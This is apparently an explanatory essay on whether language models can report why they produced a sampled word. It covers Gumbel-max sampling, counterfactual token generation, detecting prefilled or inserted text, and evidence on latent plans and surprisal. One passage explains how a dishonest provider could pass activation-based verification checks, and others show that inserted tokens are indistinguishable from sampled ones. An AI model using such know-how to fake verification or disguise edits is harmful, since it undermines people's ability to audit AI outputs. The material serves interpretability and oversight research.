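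A user may instead open a new session and paste in part of the old conversation. AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026) explains that Claude 4 models return only a summary of their reasoning and encrypt the rest, so the pasted text is unlikely to include the full reasoning. The word "quince" also now appears in a user's message, after different text, so the same weights compute different keys and values for it.

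| Case when the user asks "why?" | Visible text | Reasoning text | Same-model activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same session, nothing removed | All | All | Those that later positions can read |
| Cache deleted, same model rerun on everything | All | All | Rebuilt, apart from rounding and, in some models, expert routing |
| Reasoning removed between turns | All | None | Rebuilt as if the model had never written the reasoning |
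| Conversation replaced by a summary | Summary only | None, except what the summary mentions | Computed from the summary; the originals are lost |
| Switch to another model | Usually all | Dropped if the new model can't read it | None from the first model |
| New session with a pasted excerpt | Excerpt only | At most a summary | Computed for the excerpt in its new setting |

### Answering without the earlier replies

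Some systems go further and remove the model's own replies. Huang and colleagues tested how much this harms the next answer. Four models, including GPT-5.2, answered each user message from the second round onwards in 350 real conversations of five to ten rounds. The models saw either the full history or a version without the earlier replies, and GPT-5 judged which answer was better.

Replacing each earlier reply with a placeholder and keeping only the user's messages lowered the quality of the answers modestly, and they stayed on topic about as well as before. One-sentence summaries of the replies often worked better than the full replies. Only deleting the whole history caused a large drop in quality. One reason removing the replies had only a modest effect is that 36.4 per cent of the messages were understandable on their own.

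These results concern the next task, which is different from explaining an earlier word. The question "Why quince?" makes little sense to a model if "quince" is no longer in its context. The main experiment also can't show what models gain from their own earlier states, because the earlier replies came from the original conversations, not the models being tested. In a further run that used the models' own replies, leaving them out often made little difference. A developer who judges a system by its next answer therefore has good reason to remove text that a later explanation would need.

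Earlier replies can also make later ones worse. Huang and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 examine 729 of GPT-5.2's answers, and it flagged 14.3 per cent for carrying over something unsuitable from an earlier reply, such as settings from a previous piece of code. When the researchers replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length in 96 of these cases, all 96 problems disappeared. They conclude that the content of the earlier replies, not the length of the context, causes the problem. The test partly guarantees this result, since a model can't carry over code that has been removed.

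In one of these runs, GPT-5.2 apologised to the user for its "earlier replies", which it called "unrelated garbage text". The researchers had inserted that text, but the model treated it as its own.

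## Does anything in the context record which tokens were picked by chance?

When GPT-5.2 apologised for text that researchers had inserted, its context contained the text but no reliable information about where it came from. Even when a model did produce the text, the context doesn't show which tokens were sampled despite having a low probability.

### The draw as an equation

*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz et al., 2024) describes generation as a structural causal model, a set of equations that give each variable as a function of its direct causes. The network computes a next-token distribution from the text so far, and the sampler computes a token from that distribution and a set of noise values. The noise is exogenous, meaning that nothing in the text, the weights or the activations affects it. Once the noise values are fixed, the prompt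 determines the whole reply.

For the sampler they use the Gumbel-max trick. The program adds an independent random number g(i) to the log-probability of each token i and picks the token with the highest total:

token = argmax over i of [log p(i) + g(i)]

"Argmax" means the token for which the expression is largest, and the logarithms are natural. Each g(i) comes from the standard Gumbel distribution, in which a value falls below x with probability exp(−e^(−x)). Nearly nine in ten values lie between −1 and 3, but larger values occasionally occur.

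This rule picks every token exactly as often as its probability requires. The total for token i falls below x with probability exp(−p(i) · e^(−x)). Token i wins if its total lands at some x and all the other totals fall below x. Multiplying the chances of these events adds up the probabilities in the exponent, and they sum to one, so

P(i wins) = ∫ p(i) · e^(−x) · exp(−e^(−x)) dx = p(i)

For the fruit request, suppose the noise values were 0.2, 0.1, −0.4 and 3.6:

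| Fruit | Probability | Log-probability | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 0.60 | −0.51 | 0.2 | −0.31 |
| Mango | 0.25 | −1.39 | 0.1 | −1.29 |
| Fig | 0.12 | −2.12 | −0.4 | −2.52 |
| Quince | 0.03 | −3.51 | 3.6 | 0.09 |

The sampler picks "quince". The noise added to "quince" had to exceed about 3.2 for it to score higher than "apple", which happens in roughly 4 per cent of Gumbel draws. If that noise had been 3.0, the sampler would have picked "apple", and every activation up to that point would have been the same.

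According to *DiFR*, most current programs for running language models, including the widely used vLLM, use this equation to sample because it is efficient on graphics processors. They multiply the noise by the temperature and add it to the logits, which selects the same token as adding the unscaled noise to the log-probabilities at that temperature.

The program then appends the winning token and keeps neither the four totals nor the noise. Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Text Generation Beyond Discrete Token Sampling*, propose an exception called Mixture of Inputs. The next step receives a weighted average of the vectors for all tokens, with extra weight on the sampled one, instead of the sampled token's vector alone. If the four fruits were the whole vocabulary and the method's main parameter were set to 1, the input after "quince" would be about 65 per cent quince, 22 per cent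 apple, 9 per cent mango and 4 per cent fig. In tests with four models on four tasks, accuracy stayed the same or improved in all 16 combinations, with an average gain of 1.8 percentage points. Passing on the distribution without the extra weight usually lowered accuracy.

A model run this way would have direct evidence, starting at its lowest layer, that "apple" had been a strong candidate. It still wouldn't receive the random noise used in sampling. If someone typed "quince" into the reply and the program blended it with the distribution in the same way, the vector would be the same as if "quince" had been sampled.

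### Why a drawn token and an inserted one look the same

Suppose the reply to a request begins with "quince". Either the sampler drew the word, or someone paused the program after the request, typed the word into the reply and let generation resume. Three steps show that no later computation can differ between the two cases.

1. Both histories have the same weights and tokens, so they have the same keys and values, and the same residual stream at every position.
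2. The network computes the next-token distribution from these states, so this is also the same. Each possible next token therefore has the same chance of following in both histories.
3. Whichever token follows, the two texts match again if it is the same one, and the first step applies to the longer text.

Repeating these steps shows that every possible continuation is equally probable in both histories. That includes every possible answer to any question about the word:

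P(answer | text, drawn) = P(answer | text, inserted)

If the model claims to have chosen "quince" in 90 per cent of the runs where it did, it will also claim this in 90 per cent of the runs where the word was inserted. Better training can change the rate, but it will still be the same in both cases.

The proof assumes that the inserted word becomes the same token at the same position and that nothing else in the context mentions the edit, and it ignores rounding. It doesn't cover experiments that overwrite stored keys and values, because the states then no longer match the text. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) overwrites them to test how models detect prefills.

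Full access to the activations wouldn't help an outsider either. Some methods for checking AI providers compare samples of a model's activations with those from a trusted rerun. *DiFR* points out that a dishonest provider could write any text, run the model over it and pass such a check perfectly, so a match doesn't prove that the model's sampler produced the text.

The seed that sets the random number generator's sequence can provide a record of the draw outside the network. A trusted copy of the model can repeat each draw with the same seed, and in the tests reported in *DiFR*, over 98 per cent of its tokens matched the provider's. If the repeated draw gave "apple" where the transcript has "quince", an insertion would be a likely explanation, though a rounding difference could also cause the mismatch. Chatzi and colleagues store the generator's state at every step, which takes only 16 whole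 numbers in the software library PyTorch. They call current language models "stateless". The term is misleading for the KV cache but accurate for the noise, because ordinary generation saves nothing from which the noise could be recovered.

### Estimating whether someone edited the text

Insertions are still detectable in practice, because people rarely insert exactly what the model would have written. A model can estimate how likely it was to produce a word and compare that with how likely an editor was to write it. Lindsey holds that models must use this kind of estimate to distinguish their own words from a prefill. The wording of a passage can also reveal its source. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a prompt for having a model rephrase a passage in its own style while keeping the position, which can help separate style from content.

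Let e be the probability that someone has edited this token, q the probability that an editor would write "quince", and p the probability that the sampler would draw it. Bayes' rule gives

P(edit | quince) = e · q / [e · q + (1 − e) · p]

Suppose edits occur 1 per cent of the time and an editor would write "quince" with probability 0.2. If the model gave "quince" a probability of 0.03, the chance that an editor wrote it is 0.002 / (0.002 + 0.0297), or about 6 per cent. If the model gave it 0.0001, that chance rises to about 95 per cent. An edit and a sampled token are equally likely explanations when the model's probability is about 0.002.

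The sampler's settings also matter, since p is the probability after temperature and any filtering. A common filter, top-p sampling, keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a chosen share and excludes the rest. With a share of 0.95, it keeps only apple, mango and fig, so the sampler can never draw quince.

| Token and settings | Chance that the sampler draws it | Chance of an edit |
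|---|---|---|
| Quince, temperature 2 | 0.10 | 2% |
| Quince, temperature 1 | 0.03 | 6% |
| Quince, temperature 0.5 | 0.002 | 50% |
| Quince, temperature 1, top-p of 0.95 | 0 | 100% |
| Apple, temperature 1, editor writes "apple" with probability 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.3% |

The network computes the same logits in all four quince cases, so even a model that could recover those logits perfectly would need to know the sampler's settings to tell a 2 per cent chance of an edit from certainty.

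The last row shows that probability is a poor guide to whether an editor inserted a likely word. If an editor types "apple", it looks like a word the model would have written. If an editor drew fruits at random with the model's own four probabilities, q would equal p for every fruit, and the chance of an edit would be 1 per cent whatever the word, the same as the edit rate.

An unlikely token is not by itself evidence of interference. If nobody can edit the text, e is zero, and even a token with a probability of 0.0001 was sampled from the model. A model that attributed every surprising word to someone else would then misattribute some of its own. Of the three numbers in the formula, only p comes from the model's computation. The edit rate and the editor's habits depend on how people use the system, so the model would have to learn them in training or infer them from the conversation.

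### Reconstructing the noise

Someone who has the full distribution and the token can work out which noise values were possible. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, give a procedure for this, which they call hindsight Gumbel sampling. It produces random noise values that would have led to the observed token:

1. Draw a value for the winning total. When the scores are log-probabilities, this comes from the standard Gumbel distribution whichever token won.
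2. For every other token, draw a total from a Gumbel distribution shifted by that token's log-probability, and allow only values below the winning total.
3. Subtract each token's log-probability from its total to get its noise.

The first step is the same for likely and unlikely winners because the size of the highest total is statistically independent of which token it belongs to, as Lorberbom, Maddison and colleagues (2021) note in *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms*. An unlikely winner needs more noise to reach the same total. Quince's noise is the winning total plus 3.51, so it falls between about 2.2 and 7.2 in 95 per cent of reconstructions. If apple had come out instead, the range for its noise would have been about −0.8 to 4.2.

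The true value, 3.6, lies inside the range for quince, but the token and the distribution aren't enough to identify it. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) points out more generally that many sets of noise values lead to the same token, so nobody can recover the original set uniquely. Someone with the weights can compute the range, but a model answering "Why quince?" can no longer read the final distribution needed to compute it, and could only estimate that distribution from earlier layers.

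The reconstruction also depends on how the sampler works. Instead of using Gumbel noise, a program could draw one number u between 0 and 1 and give each fruit its own part of that interval. Suppose apple gets 0 to 0.60, quince 0.60 to 0.63, mango 0.63 to 0.88 and fig the rest. If u is 0.61, the program picks quince. Each fruit has the same probability as before, so you could not tell which method the program used from any number of ordinary samples.

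The two methods can nevertheless disagree about what would have happened under another prompt. Suppose a different request had changed the probabilities to 0.50 for apple, 0.05 for quince, 0.30 for mango and 0.15 for fig. Quince's stretch would then run from 0.50 to 0.55, and u = 0.61 would give mango, even though quince had become more likely. Gumbel-max would still give quince because it has a property called counterfactual stability, which means the outcome can switch from one token to another only if the second token's probability has risen relative to the first's.

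Ravfogel and colleagues justify their choice of Gumbel noise mainly by its long use in models of human decision-making, and Lorberbom and colleagues argue for choosing a mechanism by how well it serves its purpose. There is less room to choose when the text comes from a known program, because the code specifies the sampler. If that program is vLLM, Gumbel-max describes the mechanism that ran.

### Replaying the noise

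By reusing the same noise, researchers can test how a reply would have continued if one word had been different. This is called counterfactual generation. In the fruit example, they would replace "quince" with "apple" and generate the rest with the original noise. With new noise, any change in the rest of the reply could come from the new word, the new random draws, or both.

Chatzi and colleagues demonstrate the method with a story about Captain Lyra, written by Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta. They changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and regenerated the rest. With new noise, the story diverged within a few words and became one about a goddess and eternal youth. With the original noise, it repeated the next sentence word for word before the plot changed. In this version Maeve wished for her lost love and got him back, whereas Lyra had found treasure and lost everything she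 loved.

They then replaced one random token in answers to 2,000 real user prompts. In both models, the regenerated text stayed closer to the original when they reused the noise. The comparison is imperfect because each noise value is tied to a position in the text. If the new version is one token longer, every later noise value falls on a different point in the sentence, which can exaggerate the effect of a small change.

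The method can also reveal influences that don't show up in ordinary samples. Llama 3 8B generated census-style records for 114 fictional people, and the median income was the same for women and men. The researchers then changed each person's sex and replayed the noise. Most incomes either stayed the same or followed a familiar bias, falling when men became women and rising when women became men.

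Ravfogel and colleagues use reconstructed noise to infer how a sentence would have read if a modified model had written it. In one test, they used an editing method called MEMIT to make GPT2-XL, an older model, place the Louvre in Rome. Sentences on unrelated subjects should have stayed the same, but they typically changed by 10 to 15 per cent, measured by the number of edits needed to turn one version into the other. Among 75 sentences that originally mentioned the Louvre and Paris, 54.6 per cent of the new versions placed the museum in Rome and the rest still mentioned Paris.

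Pona and colleagues object that replaying noise preserves tokens but not their meaning. Reconstructed noise always favours the token that came out. In their example, a model playing a text adventure meets a bear and picks option 2, to hide. If the scene had involved a lion and option 2 had been to face it, the replayed noise would push the model towards the reckless choice because it has the same number. They propose keeping a description of the action fixed, such as "cautious", and favouring whichever option fits it in the new scene. This gives a more sensible answer to what the model would have done, but it no longer shows what the same random draw would have produced.

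The most recent of these methods, the "Gumbel Machine" of McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026), starts from text written by students rather than by a language model, and produces improved versions that stay close to the originals. For each token, the program reconstructs noise that would have made a language model write it. It then prompts the model for a higher-scoring version and replays the noise, scaled by a factor β that controls how strongly the noise pulls the new version towards the original.

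On a set of school summaries, this raised the similarity to the original from 0.314 to 0.560, on a scale from 0 to 1, for a model with no extra training. However, the new versions rarely matched the requested score, and the training that fixed this reduced similarity to 0.391. Four teachers then compared the trained system's versions with those from a model told only to make minimal edits. They judged the trained system's version closer to the original 64 times and the other version closer 39 times, with 97 ties.

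The students wrote their summaries without a random number generator, yet the procedure found noise for every token. It would also find noise for a "quince" that someone typed into the reply. If they typed it because they had just baked a quince tart, the reconstruction would show a high noise value for "quince" and nothing about the tart. Reconstructed noise includes whatever the model's probabilities don't explain, which may be chance or a person's reasons. McNichols and colleagues therefore call their results counterfactuals under a stand-in model, and note that real students also plan and revise.

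### Two questions in "Why quince?"

Quince had a probability of 0.03 rather than nearly zero because of the request, the weights, the activations and the temperature. A researcher can test each of these by changing it. If asking for a common fruit lowered quince's probability to 0.0001, the openness of the original request would be part of the explanation.

The other question is why quince came out rather than apple on this run. The difference between their totals separates what the network contributed from what the noise did:

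quince − apple = (−3.51 + 0.51) + (3.6 − 0.2) = −3.00 + 3.40 = 0.40

The network scored apple 3.00 higher than quince, but the noise added 3.40 more to quince than to apple. An answer such as "quince suited the request better than apple" is therefore backwards. Quince won because of the noise, and nothing about fruit explains the noise values.

A reason can be much more informative when it appears before the word. In the earlier example, the reasoning sentence that ended "pick something rarer" raised quince to 70 per cent, so it would be a genuine cause of the word. But the sampler drew the words of that sentence too, and on another run the model might have written "Apple is the obvious answer". Once a word drawn by chance is in the text, it affects all the later words in the same way as a word the user wrote.

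The same applies to likely tokens. If the model had answered "apple", its reasons for favouring apple would have explained the 60 per cent probability, but four runs in ten would still have produced another fruit. At temperature zero the program takes the most likely token, so apple's higher probability fully explains why it came out rather than quince. At ordinary temperatures even a near-certain token depends on the draw. If a reply has 200 tokens and the most likely token at each step has a probability of 0.99, the chance of picking the most likely token every time is only about 13 per cent. Most such replies contain at least one less likely token, and nothing in the text marks it.

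## Was there a plan at the earlier position that a later explanation could report?

A model asked "Why quince?" may answer that it wanted a less obvious fruit. That answer can be a true report only if the network represented this intention before the sampler drew "quince". The position at the end of the request held enough information to rank the four fruits. It may also have held a choice or a plan for later words, but the evidence on this differs between tasks and models.

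### Twenty questions

In the game of twenty questions, one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, consider a chatbot in the first player's role. They argue that it makes up each answer to fit the earlier ones, rather than picking an object at the start and keeping to it as a person would. The range of possible objects therefore shrinks with every question, although the model never chose one of them. They describe these objects as existing in superposition, meaning a distribution over everything that fits the conversation so far.

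Suppose the player gives up and asks what the object was, and the model names one that fits all its answers. If the player then regenerates that reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well. Shanahan and colleagues argue that this couldn't happen if the model had chosen an object at the start, but they don't count how often the object changes. They note that the model could easily be made to commit to an object, for instance by writing it down in text hidden from the player.

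The argument is sound, because every rerun of the reveal starts from the same internal states. If those states fixed one object and the reveal reported it, every rerun would produce that object. The states could still favour some objects over others. If a model reveals a piano in seven of ten runs and a bicycle in the other three, its states favoured the piano, and a later explanation could in principle report that.

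*Why LLMs Cannot Think and How to Fix It* (2025) applies a similar test to rock, paper, scissors. A model that has made its choice should put nearly all the probability on one of the three options when asked what it chose. The paper reserves "thought" for hidden information that affects the output and is not a deterministic function of the visible input. A standard transformer can't have thoughts in this sense, because everything in its cache is a deterministic function of that input. But a plan doesn't need to meet this definition. If the same request always leads a model to choose rock before it replies, the model has a plan, even though anyone with the weights could predict it.

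The same distinction limits a proof in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026). In hangman, one player keeps a word secret and the other guesses letters. The proof concerns a model that sees only the public conversation. Suppose the conversation so far fits two words, and the next guess requires a different reply for each. The model computes one distribution over replies from the text, and this distribution can't be right for both words. Baldelli and colleagues conclude that no such model can guarantee both that the transcript leaves more than one word possible and that the model's replies always match one fixed word.

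The proof works if the secret could have been either word after the same text, so it doesn't exclude a model whose weights make it choose "jazz" every time. That model would reply consistently, and a player who didn't know it always chose "jazz" couldn't work out the word any sooner. So a standard transformer can hold an unstated choice, but only one that the text and weights determine.

### Do models hold an unstated number or word?

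Few models seem to hold even a choice of that kind. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, told 17 models to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 without revealing it. After a fixed acknowledgement, they asked about one number, such as "Is the number you're thinking of 7?" They ran 200 separate trials for each number. If a model has fixed a number before the question and answers honestly, the ten probabilities of "yes" must add up to one:

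P(yes to 1) + P(yes to 2) + … + P(yes to 10) = 1

For 11 of the 17 models the sum was 0.05 or less, because they answered "no" to almost everything. One version of GPT-4o came close to the right total, at 1.085, but this seems to be a coincidence, because its sum was 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3 and 0.08 when it was 1 to 20. Huang and colleagues suggest that the models' answers reflect how likely a guess is to be right, and a guess among ten numbers is usually wrong. When models did answer "yes", they favoured seven, as people do when asked to name a number.

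In their second experiment, Huang and colleagues asked the model to think of an object and answer up to 250 questions comparing it with others, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. GPT-4o answered all 250 questions without contradicting itself in 13.5 per cent of 200 trials, and the smaller GPT-4o mini never did. The researchers attribute the contradictions mainly to the lack of a stored object, but their control runs weaken this conclusion. When they named the object at every step and supplied the correct rankings, GPT-4o still contradicted itself in 72.5 per cent of trials. Most of the failures therefore need another explanation, such as mistakes in comparing objects.

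The hangman experiment tests commitment more directly. Baldelli and colleagues had a model host the game for four turns and then split the conversation into branches. In one branch they asked for the secret word. In the others they asked whether it was a particular word, using five candidates that fitted the game so far, including the word given in the first branch. A run passed if the model confirmed only that word. When the program discarded the model's reasoning after each turn, as many chat services do, the four models passed in 2 to 12 per cent of 50 runs. When it kept the reasoning, they passed in 82 to 98 per cent.

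In the failed runs, a model may well have chosen a word in its reasoning on the first turn, but the program then deleted the only record of it. If the model later names "jazz" as the word it had in mind, it is guessing, whether it originally chose "fuzzy" or no word at all. Keeping a short private note worked about as well as keeping the full reasoning. When a fixed routine had the model rewrite its note at each turn, pass rates were 76 to 100 per cent, and the notes typically took fewer than 100 tokens.

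These experiments measure only models' answers, so they can't rule out that a model stored a number or word that didn't affect its answer. They also use fairly old models. Those tested by Huang and colleagues date from 2024 and early 2025. But Baldelli and colleagues also found the hangman failure in the ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude chat interfaces, which were running GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

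### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Thinking of a number is an unusual task because the next few words don't depend on the number. Preparing for later tokens is more useful in ordinary text. Training adjusts the weights to make the correct next token more probable at every position, and it can improve a later prediction by changing what an earlier position computes.

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two reasons why an earlier position might hold information that helps later ones. In pre-caching, the position computes something that isn't needed to predict its own next token, because training has rewarded computing it for later tokens. With breadcrumbs, the position computes only what helps predict its own next token, and later positions happen to benefit from the same information.

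To separate the two, they changed the training. Write ℓ(j) for the model's loss at position j, which is high when the correct next token had a low probability, and θ(i) for the weights as position i uses them. The weights are the same at every position, so the training signal adds up the effects of all these uses:

training signal = sum over all i ≤ j of ∂ℓ(j) / ∂θ(i)

The terms with i = j improve a position's own prediction, while those with i < j change the computation at an earlier position to improve a later prediction. Only the i < j terms train the model to pre-cache, and "myopic" training drops them. A myopic model can still attend to earlier positions, but it was never trained to compute anything there for later use. The difference in loss between a myopic and a normal model measures how much pre-caching helps.

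Computing information in advance for later positions helped greatly on an artificial task. The model received a series of random numbers and sometimes had to apply a sine function to each of the previous ten and output the sum. A two-layer transformer can do this if each position computes the sine of its own number in the first layer and later positions add up the results in the second. After normal training, the model did this and had a loss below 0.1. The myopic models had losses between 0.97 and 1.26, while always answering zero would have given a loss of 1.26.

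On ordinary text, the effect was small. A version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters had a loss of 3.28 after normal training and 3.40 after myopic training. A third version, which couldn't read earlier positions at all, had a loss of 5.33. The myopic model kept about 94 per cent of the benefit of reading earlier positions, which suggests that breadcrumbs provide most of that benefit at this size.

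Wu and colleagues trained models from the open Pythia family, with up to 2.8 billion parameters, and found that the gap widened with model size. They conclude that larger models plan ahead in a way that small ones can't. The gap probably does grow with model size, but by how much is uncertain. The models had normal training before the myopic training began, so part of the gap may come from incomplete adjustment. The training texts were also only 64 tokens long, which leaves little room for planning far ahead.

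Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, add a third reason, which they call circuit sharing. Because all positions use the same weights, a model that learns to compute something where it is useful will often compute it elsewhere too. In their example, a transformer trained on the board game Othello represents squares that don't affect which moves are legal next, though less reliably than squares that do. They traced the representation of these irrelevant squares mostly to circuit sharing, with a smaller contribution from pre-caching. So information that a position doesn't need for its next token isn't necessarily part of a plan.

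Rofin and colleagues then looked for planning in Gemma 2 2B, Google's open model. They removed features (directions in the residual stream that tend to stand for something recognisable) one at a time at a single position and measured how much the predictions changed. They counted a feature as pre-cached if it mainly affected later predictions, and as direct if it mainly affected the prediction of the next token. They also trained a simple linear map to predict tokens up to five places further ahead from the residual stream. If the model stored plans through pre-caching, this map should have relied on the pre-cached features. It relied more on the direct ones, which they call strong evidence for breadcrumbs.

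The evidence is strong for what the linear map can detect, mainly near-term wording in average text. A plan that forms only at special points, such as the end of a line of verse, would hardly affect the result. Pre-caching also mattered a good deal elsewhere in the same study, where small models trained on children's stories had a loss of 3.29 with myopic training and 2.53 with normal training, although grammatical features developed about equally well in both. In Gemma, the features whose later and immediate effects were most unbalanced, in either direction, often concerned code and other formal material.

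In the quince example, if the fruit is the first word of the reply, the position before it has to rank the fruits to predict the next token. That ranking would be a breadcrumb, and later positions can read any part of it that forms below the top layer. If the reply instead begins "My favourite would have to be", the position before "My" doesn't need a fruit to predict the next token, so a choice stored there would be a plan in a fuller sense.

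### Rhymes and topics

The best-known evidence of such a plan comes from Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, ending in "grab it". At the line break, before the model began the second line, they found active features that stood for "rabbit" and "habit". The model then wrote a line ending in "rabbit".

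When they then suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they added a feature for "green" instead, it wrote a different line that led up to "green". The first line was the same each time, so the altered state at the line break must have caused the new endings. To affect words several positions later, the information also had to pass through cached keys and values. A later explanation could therefore, in principle, have read this plan.

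The study is compatible with the findings on Gemma. Rhyming verse is hard to write well without planning, and the researchers looked at the point where a plan would be most useful. "Rabbit" and "habit" were both active before the line began, so a plan can include several candidates without settling on one.

Topic choice is closer to the quince question. For *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Anthropic researcher Jack Lindsey wrote eight vague prompts, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting". They generated 50 completions of each prompt at temperature 1 with the base version of Llama-3.1-70B, trained only to continue text, and with the assistant version, which had further training. For all eight prompts, the assistant version's most common topic appeared in a larger share of completions, and it named fewer different topics.

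Asvin G. and Lindsey interpret this concentration as a commitment made before the first token of the reply. It does mean that the prompt and the weights had largely determined the topic by then, but it doesn't establish that the network had already represented the topic. A model could begin "One food I find fascinating is", compute the food only at the end of that phrase, and still produce the same food nearly every time.

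In a second test, the researchers looked for signs of a stored topic. They placed the start of an answer, such as "Haggis is", after either the vague food prompt or a prompt that asked about haggis. They then measured the entropy of the model's predictions, which is higher when the probability is spread over more tokens. The assistant version had higher entropy after the vague prompt in all eight cases, as would be expected if the haggis opening clashed with a different food the model had been about to name. (One sentence in the paper states the opposite result, but the abstract and the plotted results both show higher entropy after the vague prompt.) The base model showed the reverse pattern.

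The two prompts also differ in what they ask for, so the vaguer one might raise the entropy even if the model had stored no topic. The same study's KV patching provides better evidence. Replacing the topic information stored at the user's prompt changed the model's verdict on whether someone had prefilled its answer.

The topic results also count against *Why LLMs Cannot Think and How to Fix It*, whose argument implies that a model couldn't concentrate its output on one unstated option even if the choice were deterministic. A model that had settled on a food would concentrate its output in this way. It is unclear why post-training would produce this behavior with foods and philosophers when so many assistants fail to keep to a number. One possible reason is that the topic shapes the next reply, whereas the number matters only if the user asks about it.

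### Sampling again from the same point

Resampling can test whether the choice of quince was already settled at an earlier point in the text. A researcher restores the text up to that point and has the model generate the rest many times, with the original settings but new random seeds. Every run starts from the same plan, if there is one, so the share of runs that produce quince indicates how far the choice was settled by then.

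The answer depends on where the resampling starts. Suppose a model reasons in writing first, and one run in ten includes the sentence ending "pick something rarer", which raises the chance of choosing quince to 70 per cent. If the other runs choose quince 3 per cent of the time, resampling from the end of the request will produce quince about 10 per cent of the time (0.1 × 0.70 + 0.9 × 0.03).

| Case | Quince when resampling from the end of the request | Quince when resampling from just before the fruit | What settled the choice |
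|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 3% | 3% (the same point) | The draw of "quince" |
| Reasoning that ended "pick something rarer" | About 10% | 70% | The draws that produced the sentence, then the draw of "quince" |
| A request that nearly always leads to quince | 99% | 99% | The request and the weights |

In the direct answer, "I had decided on quince" is false. The model's state at the end of the request can't have fixed the choice, because 97 per cent of runs from that state produce another fruit. The model could truthfully report that quince was a possible answer and that apple was the most likely one. In the second case, it can point to the written sentence if that is still in its context, but it can't claim to have planned on quince before writing that sentence. The model could have settled on quince before the first token only if the request nearly always leads to quince.

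A high share doesn't prove there was a plan. A model asked for the capital of France will name Paris in almost every run, however long its introduction, but it may work out the answer only when it reaches that word. To find out when the network represented the choice, researchers have to change the earlier states, as they did with the rhymes. The test also needs a temperature above zero, because at zero every run gives apple.

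The number of runs limits what the test can detect. If quince has a probability of 3 per cent, it has about a 22 per cent chance of never appearing in 50 runs. If it appears in all 50, its true probability could still be as low as about 94 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

A user can run a rough version of the test with a chat service's regenerate button, which usually restarts the whole reply, including any hidden reasoning. The model that answers "Why quince?" has only one transcript in its context, so unless someone shows it the other runs, it has to estimate how likely it was to name another fruit.

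## Can a model tell that one of its tokens was unlikely?

A model that estimates how likely it was to name a fruit other than "quince" is in effect estimating the probability of "quince". Surprisal is the negative logarithm of a token's probability, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural, so less likely tokens have higher surprisal. "Quince", at 3 per cent, has a surprisal of 3.51 nats, and "apple", at 60 per cent, has 0.51.

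A model's activations may reflect how unlikely one of its tokens was without that information affecting what the model writes about the token. A model that wrote "quince" may also call it an unusual choice without using that information, simply because quinces are rarer than apples in its training text. Researchers therefore need separate evidence that the information is present and that the model uses it in its reports.

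### Comparing the token with an earlier prediction

The exact surprisal of "quince" depends on the final distribution at the position before it, which no later position can read. But later positions can read that position's middle layers, which already contain a rough prediction. *surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026) applied the logit lens to three language models, using sentences that people had completed with a word of their own. From the first layer onwards, the words people chose most often typically had the highest probabilities, and those they chose least often had the lowest. These are averages over groups of words, so an early layer may still be far off for any one word.

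Write z(i) for the score that the logit lens gives token i at a middle layer of the position before "quince". The network could estimate the word's surprisal as

estimated surprisal = log [sum over all i of e^z(i)] − z(quince)

An attention head at the position of "quince" could obtain z(quince) directly. Its query would come from the word and its key from the partial prediction, so a close match would mean that the network had predicted the word. Lindsey suggests a candidate mechanism, "concordance heads", which compare an output with the intended one in this way.

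The network also needs the first term, which measures the combined strength of all the candidates. If quince scores 1, its probability is about 5 per cent when the only other candidate scores 4, but 50 per cent when the other candidate also scores 1.

The network could instead estimate the word's likelihood at the word's own position, without using the earlier prediction. Lindsey mentions this possibility but takes his experiments with prefilled words as evidence that some models, particularly Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, use the cached predictions. Both methods estimate the probability at temperature 1, because the sampler applies the temperature after the network has finished.

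### A surprise signal in Llama

Asvin G. and Lindsey looked for a representation of surprisal in Llama-3.1-70B, which has 80 layers. They binned residual stream vectors from layer 21 by the surprisal of the token at that position and averaged the vectors in each bin. The averages formed a curve, ordered from the least to the most surprising tokens.

Under the layer rule, layer 21 can use only what the first 20 layers computed at earlier positions. The signal must therefore come from an early partial prediction, from the text alone, or from both. Later positions can read it from layer 22 upwards, so almost three-quarters of the network can use it.

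The curve ran in a different direction when the assistant version of the model processed its own replies than when the base version processed web text. The direction also changed when the same assistant model processed another model's replies in the same chat format. A mechanism that reads surprisal from one fixed direction would therefore not work equally well on both the model's own replies and other text.

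To test what the signal does, the researchers measured its relation to entropy, the average surprisal to expect from a distribution:

H = −sum over i of p(i) · log p(i)

For the four fruits, the entropy is 0.60 × 0.51 + 0.25 × 1.39 + 0.12 × 2.12 + 0.03 × 3.51, or about 1.01 nats. If one token were certain, it would be zero.

They kept a text fixed, appended one token and measured the entropy of the following prediction. They repeated this with tokens at 20 ranks, from the most likely downwards. If H is the entropy before the token, H′ the entropy after it and S the token's surprisal, the results roughly followed a straight line:

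(H′ − H) / H ≈ a · (S − H) / H + β

The slope a was similar for the base model on web text, the assistant model on web text and the assistant model at the start of a chat reply. The intercept β was near zero on web text and strongly negative in the chats.

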